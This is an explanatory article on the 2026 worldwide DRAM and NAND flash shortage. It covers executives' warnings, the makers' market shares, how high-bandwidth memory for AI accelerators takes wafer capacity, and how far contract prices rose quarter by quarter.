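# The 2026 memory chip shortage and the AI data center demand behind it

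## The memory market and the warnings of early 2026

The 2026 memory chip shortage is a worldwide shortage of DRAM and NAND flash, the two main kinds of memory chip in phones, computers, cars and servers. Its main cause is the construction of data centers for artificial intelligence (AI), which take a growing share of what the memory makers can produce and leave less for everyone else. Prices were already climbing in 2025. At the start of 2026 one large company after another began to raise the subject with investors and reporters:

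- January 28: Elon Musk said Tesla would have to build its own chip factory, memory included, to get around a shortage he expected in three or four years, as Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla Needs to Build Its Own Factory to Make Chips* (2026) reported.
- January 29: Tim Cook said memory prices were still rising significantly and would weigh a bit more on Apple's profit margin in the next quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Apple Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).
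- February 3: Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, said two key memory companies had told him to expect no relief until 2028, as Bass (2026), in *Intel CEO says no memory shortage relief until 2028*, reported.
- Early February: Cristiano Amon, Qualcomm's chief executive, said the price and availability of memory, DRAM above all, would hold back phone makers in the coming quarters, a remark that the market research firm IDC (2026) later reprinted.
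- Week of February 9: Cisco, which makes network equipment, cited memory when it gave a weak profit outlook, and its shares had their worst fall in nearly four years, according to Mochizuki (2026), in *Rampant AI Demand for Memory Is Fueling a Growing Chip Crisis*.
- February 12: Yang Yuanqing, chief executive of the computer maker Lenovo, told Mochizuki that the imbalance was structural and would last at least through the end of the year.
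- Mid-February: The chief executive of Phison, a Taiwanese company that designs the controller chips in solid-state drives, warned that the NAND shortage could put some consumer electronics makers out of business within the year.

Executives at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and at ASUS, the Taiwanese computer maker, gave warnings of their own in the same period.

The January statements come from quarterly earnings calls, and February's coverage reported them alongside newer ones. In mid-February, Mochizuki counted Tesla, Apple and a dozen other major companies that had made such statements since New Year.

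These companies had different problems. Musk was worried about the end of the decade, and says in the transcript from MarketBeat (2026) that Tesla has a solution for memory and processors for roughly the next three years. Cook was talking about price, and the parts Apple could not get enough of that winter were processors. Intel and Qualcomm are known for processors rather than memory, so the shortage affects them through their customers, who have no use for a laptop or phone processor if they cannot get the memory to go with it. IDC also reprinted a remark by David Zinsner, Intel's finance chief, that scarce memory could limit Intel's revenue in 2026, particularly from PCs.

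### DRAM, NAND flash and HBM

Memory makers produce chips hundreds at a time on a silicon disc called a wafer, in a factory called a fab. The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafers per month. It measures shipments in bits, because chips differ in how much data they hold.

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is fast working memory that holds whatever the processor is using, such as an open document or a running game. It stores each bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep rewriting its data and loses it when the power goes off. The "16 GB memory" on a laptop's label refers to DRAM. Computers and servers use types such as DDR5, and phones use low-power versions.

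NAND flash keeps its data without power. Phones store photos and apps on it, and it is the "256 GB storage" on a phone's label. Memory cards also use NAND, as do the solid-state drives (SSDs) that have replaced spinning hard disks in most laptops. NAND is slower than DRAM but much cheaper per gigabyte, so a typical device has much more NAND than DRAM. Data centers buy NAND as enterprise SSDs. By the first quarter of 2026, enterprise customers made up 43% of the NAND market, according to Wccftech's *NAND Revenue Explodes 3.5x to a Record $46 Billion* (2026).

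High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips, often eight or twelve, that sits right beside an AI accelerator, a processor built to train and run AI models. It feeds the accelerator data far faster than ordinary memory modules could. Anyone who asks a chatbot a question is probably using HBM. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator comes with 192 gigabytes of memory, which Mochizuki puts at six times what a powerful PC needs. All other DRAM is called conventional DRAM. Both kinds start as DRAM wafers, so a maker that devotes more of its capacity to HBM has less for phones and PCs.

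### The makers

Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States produce most of the world's DRAM. Together they earned 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce cited in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). All three also make NAND, as do Kioxia of Japan and Sandisk of the United States. China has one large maker of each, CXMT for DRAM and YMTC for NAND.

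The table gives shares of revenue for that quarter. TrendForce's NAND figures come from the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *D램 이어 낸드도 AI 특수…내년 생산량 절반 선점*. The shares marked "about" are each company's revenue divided by a market total of roughly $100 billion, which is calculated from Samsung's revenue and share. The two Chinese figures are from another research firm, Counterpoint. Its DRAM figure appears in 박 (2026), in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*, and its NAND figure in Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*.

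| Maker | Country | Share of DRAM revenue | Share of NAND revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| SK hynix | South Korea | 28.7% | about 18% |
| Micron | United States | 20.6% | about 14% |
| Kioxia | Japan | none | 15% |
| Sandisk | United States | none | about 11% |
| CXMT | China | 9% | none |
| YMTC | China | none | 13% |

Most of the rest of the DRAM market belongs to Taiwanese firms such as Nanya and Winbond, which make older types of chip that the three leaders are phasing out. These firms have only about 3% of the market, but they were growing faster than any of the leaders.

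A NAND maker's rank depends on whether it is measured by revenue or by bits shipped. YMTC shipped 16% of all NAND bits in the quarter, the third-largest share in the world, but ranked fifth in revenue. Choi attributes this to YMTC's lower prices and its few server products. Samsung shipped 24% of the bits and earned 28% of the revenue. The makers that gained revenue share that quarter were those with the largest proportion of their NAND sales in enterprise SSDs, rather than those with the most factory capacity.

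The ranking of the largest DRAM suppliers was also fairly new when the warnings came. SK hynix led in the third quarter of 2025, with 33.2% of the market to Samsung's 32.6%, according to Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025). Samsung retook the lead in the fourth quarter with 36%, ahead of SK hynix at 32.1% and Micron at 22.4%, according to TrendForce figures reported by Evertiq (2026). A buyer turned away by one of the three in February 2026 had two other large suppliers to try, but both were also short of memory.

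### How memory is sold

Large buyers and memory makers agree on a contract price, which holds for a month, a quarter or longer. Traders and smaller buyers who need chips at once pay the spot price, which can change daily and usually moves first. The contract price follows at the next round of talks, so the date of those talks can matter a good deal in a rising market. In the last quarter of 2025, Samsung's average selling price for DRAM rose by about 40% and Micron's by about 17%. TrendForce, as reported by Evertiq, attributed Micron's smaller rise to its having settled contracts earlier than its Korean rivals. HBM prices moved less than those of conventional DRAM, which held back SK hynix's average.

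The third way to buy is a long-term agreement, which reserves supply for a year or more, sometimes with a prepayment or a price range. During the shortage, some buyers' terms got shorter. A manager at a laptop maker told Mochizuki that Samsung had begun to review its supply contracts about every quarter instead of the usual once a year. But TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) describes the largest customers relying less on the spot market and signing long-term agreements, which might make prices less volatile than in past cycles.

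By December 2026, nearly half of the DRAM that customers were buying came under a price ceiling in a long-term agreement, according to TrendForce figures reported by Evertiq. TrendForce said price increases were slowing partly because of these ceilings and partly because PC and phone makers could not absorb much more. Most NAND suppliers had already promised half of their 2027 capacity, 박 reported. Companies without long-term agreements have to compete for the remaining supply.

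### Glut, shortage and the slump of 2022–2023

The memory market has swung between glut and shortage for decades. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build and equip. When prices are high, every maker wants a new one, and the new capacity tends to arrive at about the same time, often after demand has cooled. By then the makers have already spent the money, so they usually keep producing at low prices rather than idle the machines. Chips of the same type from different companies are also nearly interchangeable, so sellers compete mainly on price.

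Buyers make the price swings wider. Memory is a small part of most products, but nobody can ship a phone without it, so a fairly small shortfall can raise the price a lot. In February 2026 the brokerage GF Securities estimated that DRAM supply was 4% short of demand and NAND supply 3% short. The true gap was probably larger, since the estimates left out the low stocks that some industries were holding. Mochizuki, who reported those estimates, also found that the price of one type of DRAM had risen 75% between December and January. Likewise, a modest surplus is enough to wipe out the makers' profits.

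The memory market's last full cycle began with the pandemic, when people bought computers and phones for working at home. DRAM sales reached $26.6 billion in the third quarter of 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Increases DRAM Market Share to 44% in Q3*. Demand for devices then fell, and the market slumped severely through 2022 and most of 2023. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron cut production to steady prices.

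The NAND business was doing badly in the third quarter of 2023. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Leads NAND Market in Q3* reported worldwide sales of $9.2 billion, a 2.9% rise from the previous quarter that took output cuts by every major supplier. Sales were still falling at Kioxia, by 8.6%, and at Micron, by 5.2%. A company that is holding back production in its existing fabs is unlikely to rush to build another, which is probably part of why so little spare capacity was available two years later.

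The market recovered in 2024, with AI data centers as the new customer. SK hynix, an early leader in HBM, more than doubled its sales that year. DRAM revenue reached $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, up 30.9% from the previous quarter and more than 50% above the same quarter of 2021. The growth at that stage still had several sources, which Evertiq listed as higher contract prices for conventional DRAM, more bits shipped and more HBM.

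Higher prices soon became the main driver of revenue growth. NAND makers took in $46 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2023, according to Wccftech. In the third quarter, NAND revenue was around five times the figure a year earlier, while makers shipped only 14% more bits, as Choi found. DRAM revenue in the same quarter was $192.6 billion, more than four and a half times as much as a year earlier.

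## How AI servers took memory capacity from other products

AI data centers reduced the supply of memory for other products because they need both high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for their accelerators and a great deal of conventional DRAM for their servers. A wafer of HBM holds only about a third as many gigabytes as a wafer of conventional DRAM. The demand for conventional DRAM probably explains more of the shortage, although news coverage in early 2026 mostly emphasized HBM.

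### Why an accelerator needs HBM

A chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the accelerator has to read the billions of numbers that make up the model, along with a stored record of the conversation so far. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, explain that this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so the accelerator spends much of its time waiting. Its speed is limited by bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second.

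Nvidia's GB200 combines two Blackwell accelerators with one general-purpose processor, and Nvidia lists the bandwidth of both kinds of memory in it. Each accelerator can read its 186 gigabytes of HBM at 8 terabytes per second, so reading all of it takes about 23 milliseconds. The general-purpose processor uses low-power DRAM of the type found in phones, which delivers at most 512 gigabytes per second. Reading 186 gigabytes from that would take more than a third of a second. A model that filled the accelerator's memory could therefore produce about 43 tokens per second for each user from HBM, and fewer than three from the phone-type memory. (One reading can serve many users at once, and there are tricks for getting more than one token from it, but the ratio stays much the same.)

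In August 2026, Raghu Sriramaneni, who works on HBM design at Micron, said that accelerators' computing performance roughly triples every two years while HBM bandwidth less than doubles (TrendForce, *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens*, 2026). Accelerator designers have responded to this widening gap by putting more HBM on each chip. TrendForce (2026) estimated in January that HBM demand had grown by more than 130% in 2025 and would grow by more than 70% in 2026.

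HBM gets its bandwidth from its large number of connections, which are not especially fast individually. In Scientific American's *The AI boom has a memory problem*, computer architecture researcher Hadi Esmaeilzadeh compares this to adding lanes to a highway. More than 1,000 wires run between the accelerator and each stack of HBM3E, the generation used in Blackwell, and the next generation, HBM4, doubles the number of data connections. An ordinary circuit board has no room for wiring this dense, so the stack and the accelerator sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wires. Memory makers stack the DRAM vertically because only two edges of the accelerator are free for memory.

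### How a stack is built and why it uses more wafer

To turn a DRAM wafer into HBM, the maker etches tiny vertical holes through the silicon and fills them with metal. These connections, called through-silicon vias, carry power and data between the stacked chips. The maker then grinds the wafer thin, adds microscopic solder bumps and bonds eight or twelve of the chips on top of a base chip, which handles communication with the accelerator. Production takes more than six months from the start of the wafer to the finished package, one and a half to two months longer than for DDR5, according to TrendForce figures reported by TweakTown in 2024.

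The vertical connections in HBM chips take up space that could otherwise store data. Patel and colleagues report that SK hynix's HBM3 holds 0.16 gigabits per square millimeter, while one of the company's DDR4 chips holds 0.296. HBM3 therefore needs 85% more silicon than that DDR4 chip to store the same amount of data.

Stacking adds losses of its own, because one bad bond can ruin a whole stack of good chips. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, an eight-layer stack, which has eight bonds counting the one to the base chip, comes out right 92% of the time, and a twelve-layer stack 89% of the time. Patel and colleagues use the same example but give 87% for twelve layers. They say real losses are worse, since small misalignments add up as the stack gets taller. They think the earlier step of making the wafers causes even greater losses, partly because it is hard to deliver enough power up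 through the layers.

Published estimates of the combined effect differ considerably. In 2024 TrendForce figures reported in I-Connect007's *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer Input*, HBM uses 60% more wafer area than DDR5, and only 50–60% of that area is usable. If nearly all DDR5 chips work, HBM needs roughly three times as much wafer per gigabyte. But TrendForce figures reported by TweakTown the same year, a chip 35–45% larger and a yield 20–30% lower, imply a ratio of only about two.

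The makers' own number is three. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) refer to a "3-to-1 trade ratio with DDR5" that rises with each generation of HBM. By June 2026 Manish Bhatia, Micron's head of operations, was putting it at more than three, according to S&P Global (2026). Micron has some interest in a high number, because it helps justify a high price for HBM. TrendForce's later estimates provide a check:

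- At the end of 2025, HBM took 18% of DRAM wafers and supplied 8% of DRAM bits, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026). A conventional wafer therefore carried about 2.5 times as many bits as an HBM wafer.
- For the end of 2026, TrendForce expected 22% of wafers and 9% of bits, which gives a ratio of about 2.9.

These percentages are rounded, so either ratio could be off by a few tenths, but both are close to Micron's number. TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025) explains that HBM4's extra connections make each chip larger, which is a physical reason for the ratio to rise. Sriramaneni described a recent package with two accelerator chips and eight twelve-layer stacks of HBM4, in which memory makes up about 90% of the silicon.

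### The memory in one Nvidia rack

Nvidia sells its accelerators in racks of 72 that each work as a single computer. Mochizuki gave 192 gigabytes of memory for each Blackwell accelerator and 13.4 terabytes for the rack, but 72 accelerators with 192 gigabytes each would have 13.8 terabytes. Nvidia's specification lists 372 gigabytes per pair of accelerators, or 186 each, which does add up to 13.4 terabytes. The memory stacks probably hold 192 gigabytes in total, of which 186 are usable.

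Besides the 13.4 terabytes of HBM, each rack has 36 general-purpose processors that use LPDDR5X, the low-power DRAM in current high-end phones. The table adds the two later versions of the rack, using Nvidia's specifications for the GB300 and Vera Rubin.

| Rack | HBM | Phone-type DRAM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 13.4 TB | 17 TB | about 30 TB |
| GB300 NVL72 | 20 TB | 17 TB | 37 TB |
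| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 20.7 TB | up to 54 TB | up to about 75 TB |

The GB200 rack already had more LPDDR, the type of memory used in phones, than HBM. A fully equipped Vera Rubin rack has more than two and a half times as much LPDDR as HBM. Micron, which sells LPDDR modules for servers, said they use a third of the power of ordinary server modules.

Mochizuki wrote that one NVL72 rack uses enough memory for a thousand high-end smartphones. At 12 gigabytes per phone, this is about right for the HBM alone, but it understates the effect on phone makers. At three times the wafer capacity per gigabyte, the 13.4 terabytes of HBM in a GB200 NVL72 rack use as much capacity as about 40 terabytes of conventional DRAM. With its 17 terabytes of LPDDR5X included, the rack uses as much wafer capacity as the memory for roughly 4,800 phones. The same calculation for a full Vera Rubin rack gives nearly 10,000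 phones.

### From 19% to 23% of DRAM wafers

HBM took 19% of DRAM wafer output in 2025 and would take 23% in 2026, according to the TrendForce estimates that Mochizuki reported. That would cut conventional DRAM's share from 81% to 77%. If the total number of wafers had stayed the same, conventional DRAM would have lost about 5% of its wafers.

The supply of conventional DRAM was still growing, because the makers added some wafers and newer manufacturing processes fit more bits on each one. In December 2025, IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) forecast that DRAM supply would grow by 16% in 2026, which it called below historical norms, and Micron expected industry shipments to grow by about 20%. If HBM's share of the bits went from 8% to 9%, as TrendForce estimated, these forecasts mean that the supply of conventional DRAM would grow by 15–19%. Buyers of conventional DRAM as a group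 were therefore due to receive more than the year before, but they ran short because they wanted even more.

The move to HBM probably could not have caused the shortage alone. Micron at first expected DRAM demand to grow by a percentage in the high teens in 2025. If demand had kept growing at that rate, supply would have roughly kept up in 2026, even with the extra wafers going to HBM. But the 5% loss from moving wafers to HBM was about as large as the whole 4% gap in GF Securities' estimate, and it made a large difference to the price because the market was already tight.

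One year is a short period for judging HBM's effect on other products. HBM took around 14% of DRAM capacity at the end of 2024, according to TweakTown. A rise to 22% by the end of 2026, TrendForce's figure, would take about 9% of conventional DRAM's wafers over two years. TrendForce expects HBM to reach 30% by the end of 2027, which would take a further 10% in a single year. On those numbers, the effect on other products will be about twice as large in 2027 as in 2026.

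### The demand for ordinary server memory

Training a model mostly occupies accelerators. Once many people use the model, the data center also needs ordinary servers to run searches, databases and other software around it. According to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026), this changed what the large cloud companies bought. They had wanted HBM, LPDDR5X and the largest server modules, but as AI use spread, they started placing aggressive orders for ordinary server modules of every size.

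During 2025, Micron raised its forecast for growth in the number of servers sold that year from 10% to the high teens. It also raised its estimate of growth in DRAM demand to the low 20s in percentage terms. Each new generation of server holds more memory, so demand can rise quickly even when the number of servers does not. In October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) forecast that the number of servers would grow only about 4% in 2026, but that the shortage would continue because each server would hold more memory.

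Some of this demand came from the large cloud companies stockpiling DDR5, which they began doing in the third quarter of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. It is hard to tell how much they set aside, and any stockpile could later reduce their orders.

Memory makers could not ship much more DRAM. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Samsung's and SK hynix's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, each grew by only a few percent, and Micron's fell by about 4%.

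Phone makers faced competition for LPDDR memory in particular. TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026) describes both the current generation of LPDDR and the older LPDDR4X as undersupplied, even though phone demand is usually weak in the first quarter. AI servers use the current generation, so their demand can directly explain that part of the shortage. They have little use for LPDDR4X, which is scarce more because memory makers are moving away from older products.

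DDR4, the type of computer memory that came before DDR5, also lost manufacturing capacity. *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* (2026), a technical paper on cheaper memory modules, cites a forecast that DDR4 capacity would fall by the end of 2026 to between a quarter and a third of its level in early 2025. This made it harder for companies to save money by staying with the older type, as they often could in earlier shortages.

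### Why the makers could not simply produce more

The slump pushed DRAM makers' profit margins below zero in 2023, according to ICTbusiness' *Samsung Reclaims Top Memory Spot in 4Q25*. Makers would have had to approve much of the capacity that would have helped in 2026 around that time. This cause is harder to measure than the others because it is difficult to say how many fabs they would have started in better years, but it is consistent with how little spare capacity they had when demand returned.

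The most immediate limit was cleanroom space. Memory makers can buy more machines fairly quickly, but they need cleanrooms to put them in. Micron said in December 2025 that the industry needed more cleanrooms and that these were taking longer to build. It expected its own DRAM growth in 2026 to come mainly from a newer process that puts more bits on each wafer. TrendForce's *High Server DRAM Demand Drives Expansion by Major Suppliers* says Micron's existing cleanrooms are short of space, so the company can't expand much until a new American fab is ready.

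Memory makers also had little stock to draw on. TrendForce reported in January 2026 that their inventories were close to running out and that they could ship more only by producing more. After SK hynix's earnings call, TrendForce reported that the company expected its DRAM inventory to shrink further in the second half of the year. The supply gap therefore raised prices immediately in early 2026, whereas larger inventories might have covered a gap of a few percent for months and given buyers some time to adjust.

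### When conventional DRAM became more profitable than HBM

Memory makers originally moved wafers to HBM because it earned more. An HBM wafer holds about a third as many gigabytes as a DDR5 wafer, so HBM has to sell for about three times as much per gigabyte to bring in the same revenue. In the second quarter of 2025 it sold for more than four times the price of DDR5, according to TrendForce, so an HBM wafer brought in at least a third more revenue.

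HBM's profit advantage over conventional DRAM disappeared within a year. HBM prices are usually set a year at a time, and Nvidia had begun negotiating its 2026 supply in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power. I-Connect007 reports that early prices for 2026 were well below those of 2025. Conventional DRAM prices, which change every quarter or faster, rose steeply soon afterward. TrendForce had predicted in October 2025 that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM in the first quarter of 2026. In June 2026, it found that this had happened, with a wafer used for 64-gigabyte DDR5 server modules bringing in more revenue and profit than a wafer of HBM. By the middle of the year, according to TechInsights, HBM was selling at close to the same price as conventional DRAM despite costing about three times as much to make.

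Samsung confirmed the reversal on its April 30 earnings call. It said it was aware of the view that it should make more server DDR5 instead of HBM, but expected the profit gap to narrow considerably in 2027 (Financial News, 2026). Samsung spoke of a balanced product mix, while SK hynix wanted to redesign its long-term agreements, according to Digital Today.

There were several reports of makers moving capacity back:

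- Before Samsung's call, TweakTown's *Samsung shifts focus from HBM to DDR5 modules* reported that the company would scale back older HBM and redirect about 80,000 wafers a month to other DRAM.
- In June, Korean media reported that SK hynix was slowing the conversion of production lines to HBM4 and shifting capacity toward conventional DRAM, as Chiang (2026), in *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push*, recounts. SK hynix apparently believed it could still meet the demand for Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, according to Wccftech's *After Earning Major Profits From HBM, SK Hynix Now Plans To Prioritize DDR5*.
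- In July, Samsung and SK hynix were reportedly giving any additional or flexible capacity to server DDR5 and other conventional memory, while still producing all the HBM they had promised. This comes from Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*.

These reports describe limited changes, and most rely on unnamed sources. The makers had already committed most of their HBM. Micron, for example, had agreed on price and volume for its entire 2026 HBM supply by December 2025. Some of the capacity that makers could still shift went to server memory, which added little to the supply for phones or PCs.

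In June, TrendForce estimated HBM's wafer share for 2026 at 22%, compared with the 23% that Mochizuki had reported in February. The estimate for 2025 was also one percentage point lower, so the expected increase was still four points.

Memory makers also had good reason to keep making HBM, because prices for 2027 were still open. TrendForce expected 2027 contracts to be several times as expensive, since the makers could now threaten to use the wafers for DDR5. By September the incentive seemed to be turning back toward HBM. Farooqui (2026) reported in *Samsung may outsource DDR5 production to make more expensive HBM* that Samsung might hand some DDR5 production to another company to free up its own lines. In October, 박 (2026) wrote in *범용D램 공급난 내년 지속… 삼전닉스 가격협상력 커진다* that capacity was concentrating on HBM and that the shortage of conventional DRAM was expected to last into 2027.

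The reversal therefore slowed the shift of wafers to HBM somewhat, for part of the year at most. Higher profits on HBM also cannot explain why conventional DRAM stayed in short supply through 2026, because conventional DRAM was more profitable for much of that time.

### Why NAND ran short as well

NAND and HBM come from different production lines with different equipment, so a maker cannot turn a NAND wafer into HBM. Two of the largest NAND makers, Kioxia and Sandisk, do not make DRAM. IDC's December 2025 analysis says that every wafer used for HBM is one denied to a phone's memory or a laptop's SSD, but this is true only of the phone's DRAM, not the NAND in the SSD.

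DRAM and NAND production are indirectly connected because Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make both and have to divide their money and cleanroom space between them. TrendForce reported in late 2025 that Samsung was focusing on DRAM as it rearranged capacity at its Pyeongtaek site. This probably held back the growth of NAND somewhat, though there is no good estimate of how much.

The larger cause was demand for enterprise SSDs. AI data centers need storage for training data, saved copies of models and the files that users and AI agents create. TrendForce forecast in January that enterprise SSDs would become the largest use of NAND in 2026. Hard disks are cheaper per gigabyte, but Western Digital and Seagate had already sold nearly all the drives they could make for data centers that year, so some of the demand moved to large SSDs. At the end of 2025, several large cloud companies were testing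 Micron SSDs that hold 122 and 245 terabytes.

NAND makers were slow to add capacity after cutting output in 2023. In January 2026, TrendForce described them as limiting capacity and putting profit first, including by moving supply from laptop SSDs to data center SSDs. High-capacity, low-cost NAND was in especially short supply. Inventories were also falling. SK hynix said early in 2026 that its NAND inventory had been shrinking since the second half of 2025 and was down to about the same level as its DRAM inventory.

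IDC had expected NAND supply to grow by 17% in 2026, and Micron had expected shipments to grow by about 20%. In the third quarter, NAND bits grew by only 14% from a year earlier, according to Choi. Allocating more wafers to conventional DRAM would not have changed that, and ending the DRAM shortage would not by itself end the NAND shortage.

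## How far memory prices rose

At the end of 2026, large buyers were paying roughly four times as much for conventional DRAM as in the last quarter of 2025, and between three and four times as much for NAND. Most of the increase came in the first half of the year. These estimates rest largely on TrendForce's forecasts of contract prices. They can be checked against the revenue that memory makers later report, because when shipments grow only slightly from one quarter to the next, revenue rises only slightly faster than the average price.

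### Forecasts and outcomes by quarter

TrendForce first expected NAND contract prices to rise by just 5–10% in the last quarter of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *NAND Flash Prices to Rise 5–10% in 4Q25*. TrendForce's *NAND Flash Wafer Supply Tightens Further* (2025) reported that by November, prices had risen by more than 60% in one month for some of the NAND wafers that makers sell to producers of memory cards and USB drives. DRAM revenue grew by 29.4% that quarter while shipments barely changed, so the average DRAM price rose by about 25% or slightly more.

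TrendForce initially forecast that prices would rise 55–60% for conventional DRAM and 33–38% for NAND in the first quarter of 2026. On February 2, *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (TrendForce, 2026) raised these forecasts to 90–95% and 55–60%. PC sales had been better than expected, and even large PC makers with reserved supply were running down their stocks. TrendForce expected the price of PC memory to at least double during the quarter, which would be a record quarterly rise.

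The table compares TrendForce's price forecasts with changes in revenue, both relative to the previous quarter. The later forecasts come from EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). The second-quarter DRAM revenue figure comes from TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*. The NAND figure covers only the five largest makers and comes from NewMaxx's *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ* (2026).

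| Quarter of 2026 | Conventional DRAM price (forecast) | DRAM revenue (outcome) | NAND price (forecast) | NAND revenue (outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +90–95% | about +81% | +55–60% | about +87% |
| Second | +58–63% | +59.5% | +70–75% | +77% |
| Third | +13–18% | +24.5% | +10–15% | +23% |
| Fourth | +10–15% | not yet known | +8–13% | not yet known |

The two first-quarter revenue figures are calculated. DRAM revenue rose about 81%, from about $53.6 billion to $97 billion. That fits a 90–95% rise in conventional DRAM prices, since makers had already fixed most HBM prices for the year, which held back total revenue. Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices predicted to jump 63% in Q2, NAND up to 75%* gives 90–95% as the actual rise, though it may only be repeating the forecast.

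The February forecast for NAND prices was probably too low. The five largest makers had revenue of $21.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *AI Server Storage Demand Surges*, and the whole market had revenue of $46 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If the five makers' market share in the last quarter of 2025 was 86%, as it was in the third quarter of 2026, total revenue rose by about 87%. NAND makers had few extra chips to ship, so prices must have risen by well over 60%. TrendForce did raise its NAND forecast again after February.

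On TrendForce's forecasts, conventional DRAM that cost $100 in the last quarter of 2025 would cost $190–195 in the first quarter of 2026 and $300–318 in the second, about three times as much after six months. It would then cost $339–375 in the third quarter and $373–431 in the fourth. Because the fourth-quarter rise of 10–15% applies to a much higher price, it adds $34–56, equal to 34–56% of the price a year earlier.

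The same calculation for NAND gives $313–364 in the fourth quarter, or around $400 if the first-quarter price rose nearly as much as revenue did.

### Where other reports differ

In October, TrendForce cited several reports of DRAM contract prices rising about 80% in the second quarter, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth (东方财富网, *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%*, 2026). Together, these increases would triple the price in nine months, while TrendForce's own forecasts would roughly double it.

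The revenue figures fit the lower set better. DRAM revenue doubled between the first and third quarters, from $97 billion to $192.6 billion. Price rises of 80% and 40% would have multiplied revenue by 2.5 even if shipments had not grown. HBM was too small a part of the market to explain the difference. The higher figures may still be accurate for some products, or for buyers who had no price ceiling in a long-term agreement.

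The chairman of ADATA, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules and SSDs, said that memory makers had notified customers of third-quarter price rises of 20–30% for DRAM and 35–40% for NAND. TrendForce's *Memory Rally Extends as ADATA Reportedly Sees Q3 DRAM Prices Up 20-30%* (2026) describes this as broadly in line with its forecast, but the NAND figures are about three times as high as the forecast. Since DRAM revenue rose 24.5% with modest growth in shipments, the average price probably rose around 20%, slightly more than TrendForce had forecast for conventional DRAM. ADATA's NAND figure looks too high for the market as a whole, because NAND revenue rose only 23%.

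It is too early for a final fourth-quarter figure. In early December, 东方财富网's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026) reported that DRAM prices agreed for October to December were more than 10% above those of the previous three months, consistent with TrendForce's 10–15%. 财联社's *10月DRAM价格再创新高，机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026) reported that one maker asked for 15–20% more in the fourth-quarter talks, but customers resisted, which delayed large deals.

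In November, TrendForce cut its forecast for the fourth-quarter rise in NAND prices from 15–20% to 8–13%, after Chinese cloud companies sharply reduced their orders of enterprise SSDs for 2027 (권, 2026, *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*).

### A check from Counterpoint

Counterpoint's figures provide a check on the price rise that doesn't depend on TrendForce's forecasts. They show that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was up 369% from a year earlier, while bit shipments rose about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Revenue per bit was therefore about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier (4.69 ÷ 1.04).

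TrendForce's series shows nearly the same increase. A rise of about 25% in late 2025, followed by the three increases forecast for 2026, would multiply the price by 4.2 to 4.8. The match is imperfect evidence because Counterpoint's average includes HBM. TechRadar's article could also mean that shipments grew 4% from the previous quarter, not over the year. If they grew 16% over the year, as IDC had forecast, revenue per bit rose about fourfold.

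Counterpoint put the average DRAM price at $1.90 per gigabit, compared with a peak of about $1 for server modules in the 2018 boom. HBM revenue nearly doubled in the third quarter, but HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell because sales of conventional DRAM grew faster.

For NAND, revenue per bit was about 4.4 times that of a year earlier.

### The price of a single chip

News reports often quote the contract price of a benchmark PC memory chip, the 8-gigabit (one-gigabyte) DDR4. DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price-tracking service, put it at $26 in September 2026 and $27.50 in October. In November it reached a record $28, according to 东方财富网's *NAND合约价23个月来首次下跌！存储超级周期见顶之争升温* (2026). The chip cost $2.90 when DRAMeXchange began tracking it in June 2016.

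Reports differ on how long this chip's price had been rising. Rojas (2026), in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*, calls October the 19th monthly gain in a row, whereas 이데일리 (2026), in *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화*, calls November the eighth. Both could be nearly right if the price never fell during those 19 months but stayed flat in March 2026, as contract prices often do between rounds of talks.

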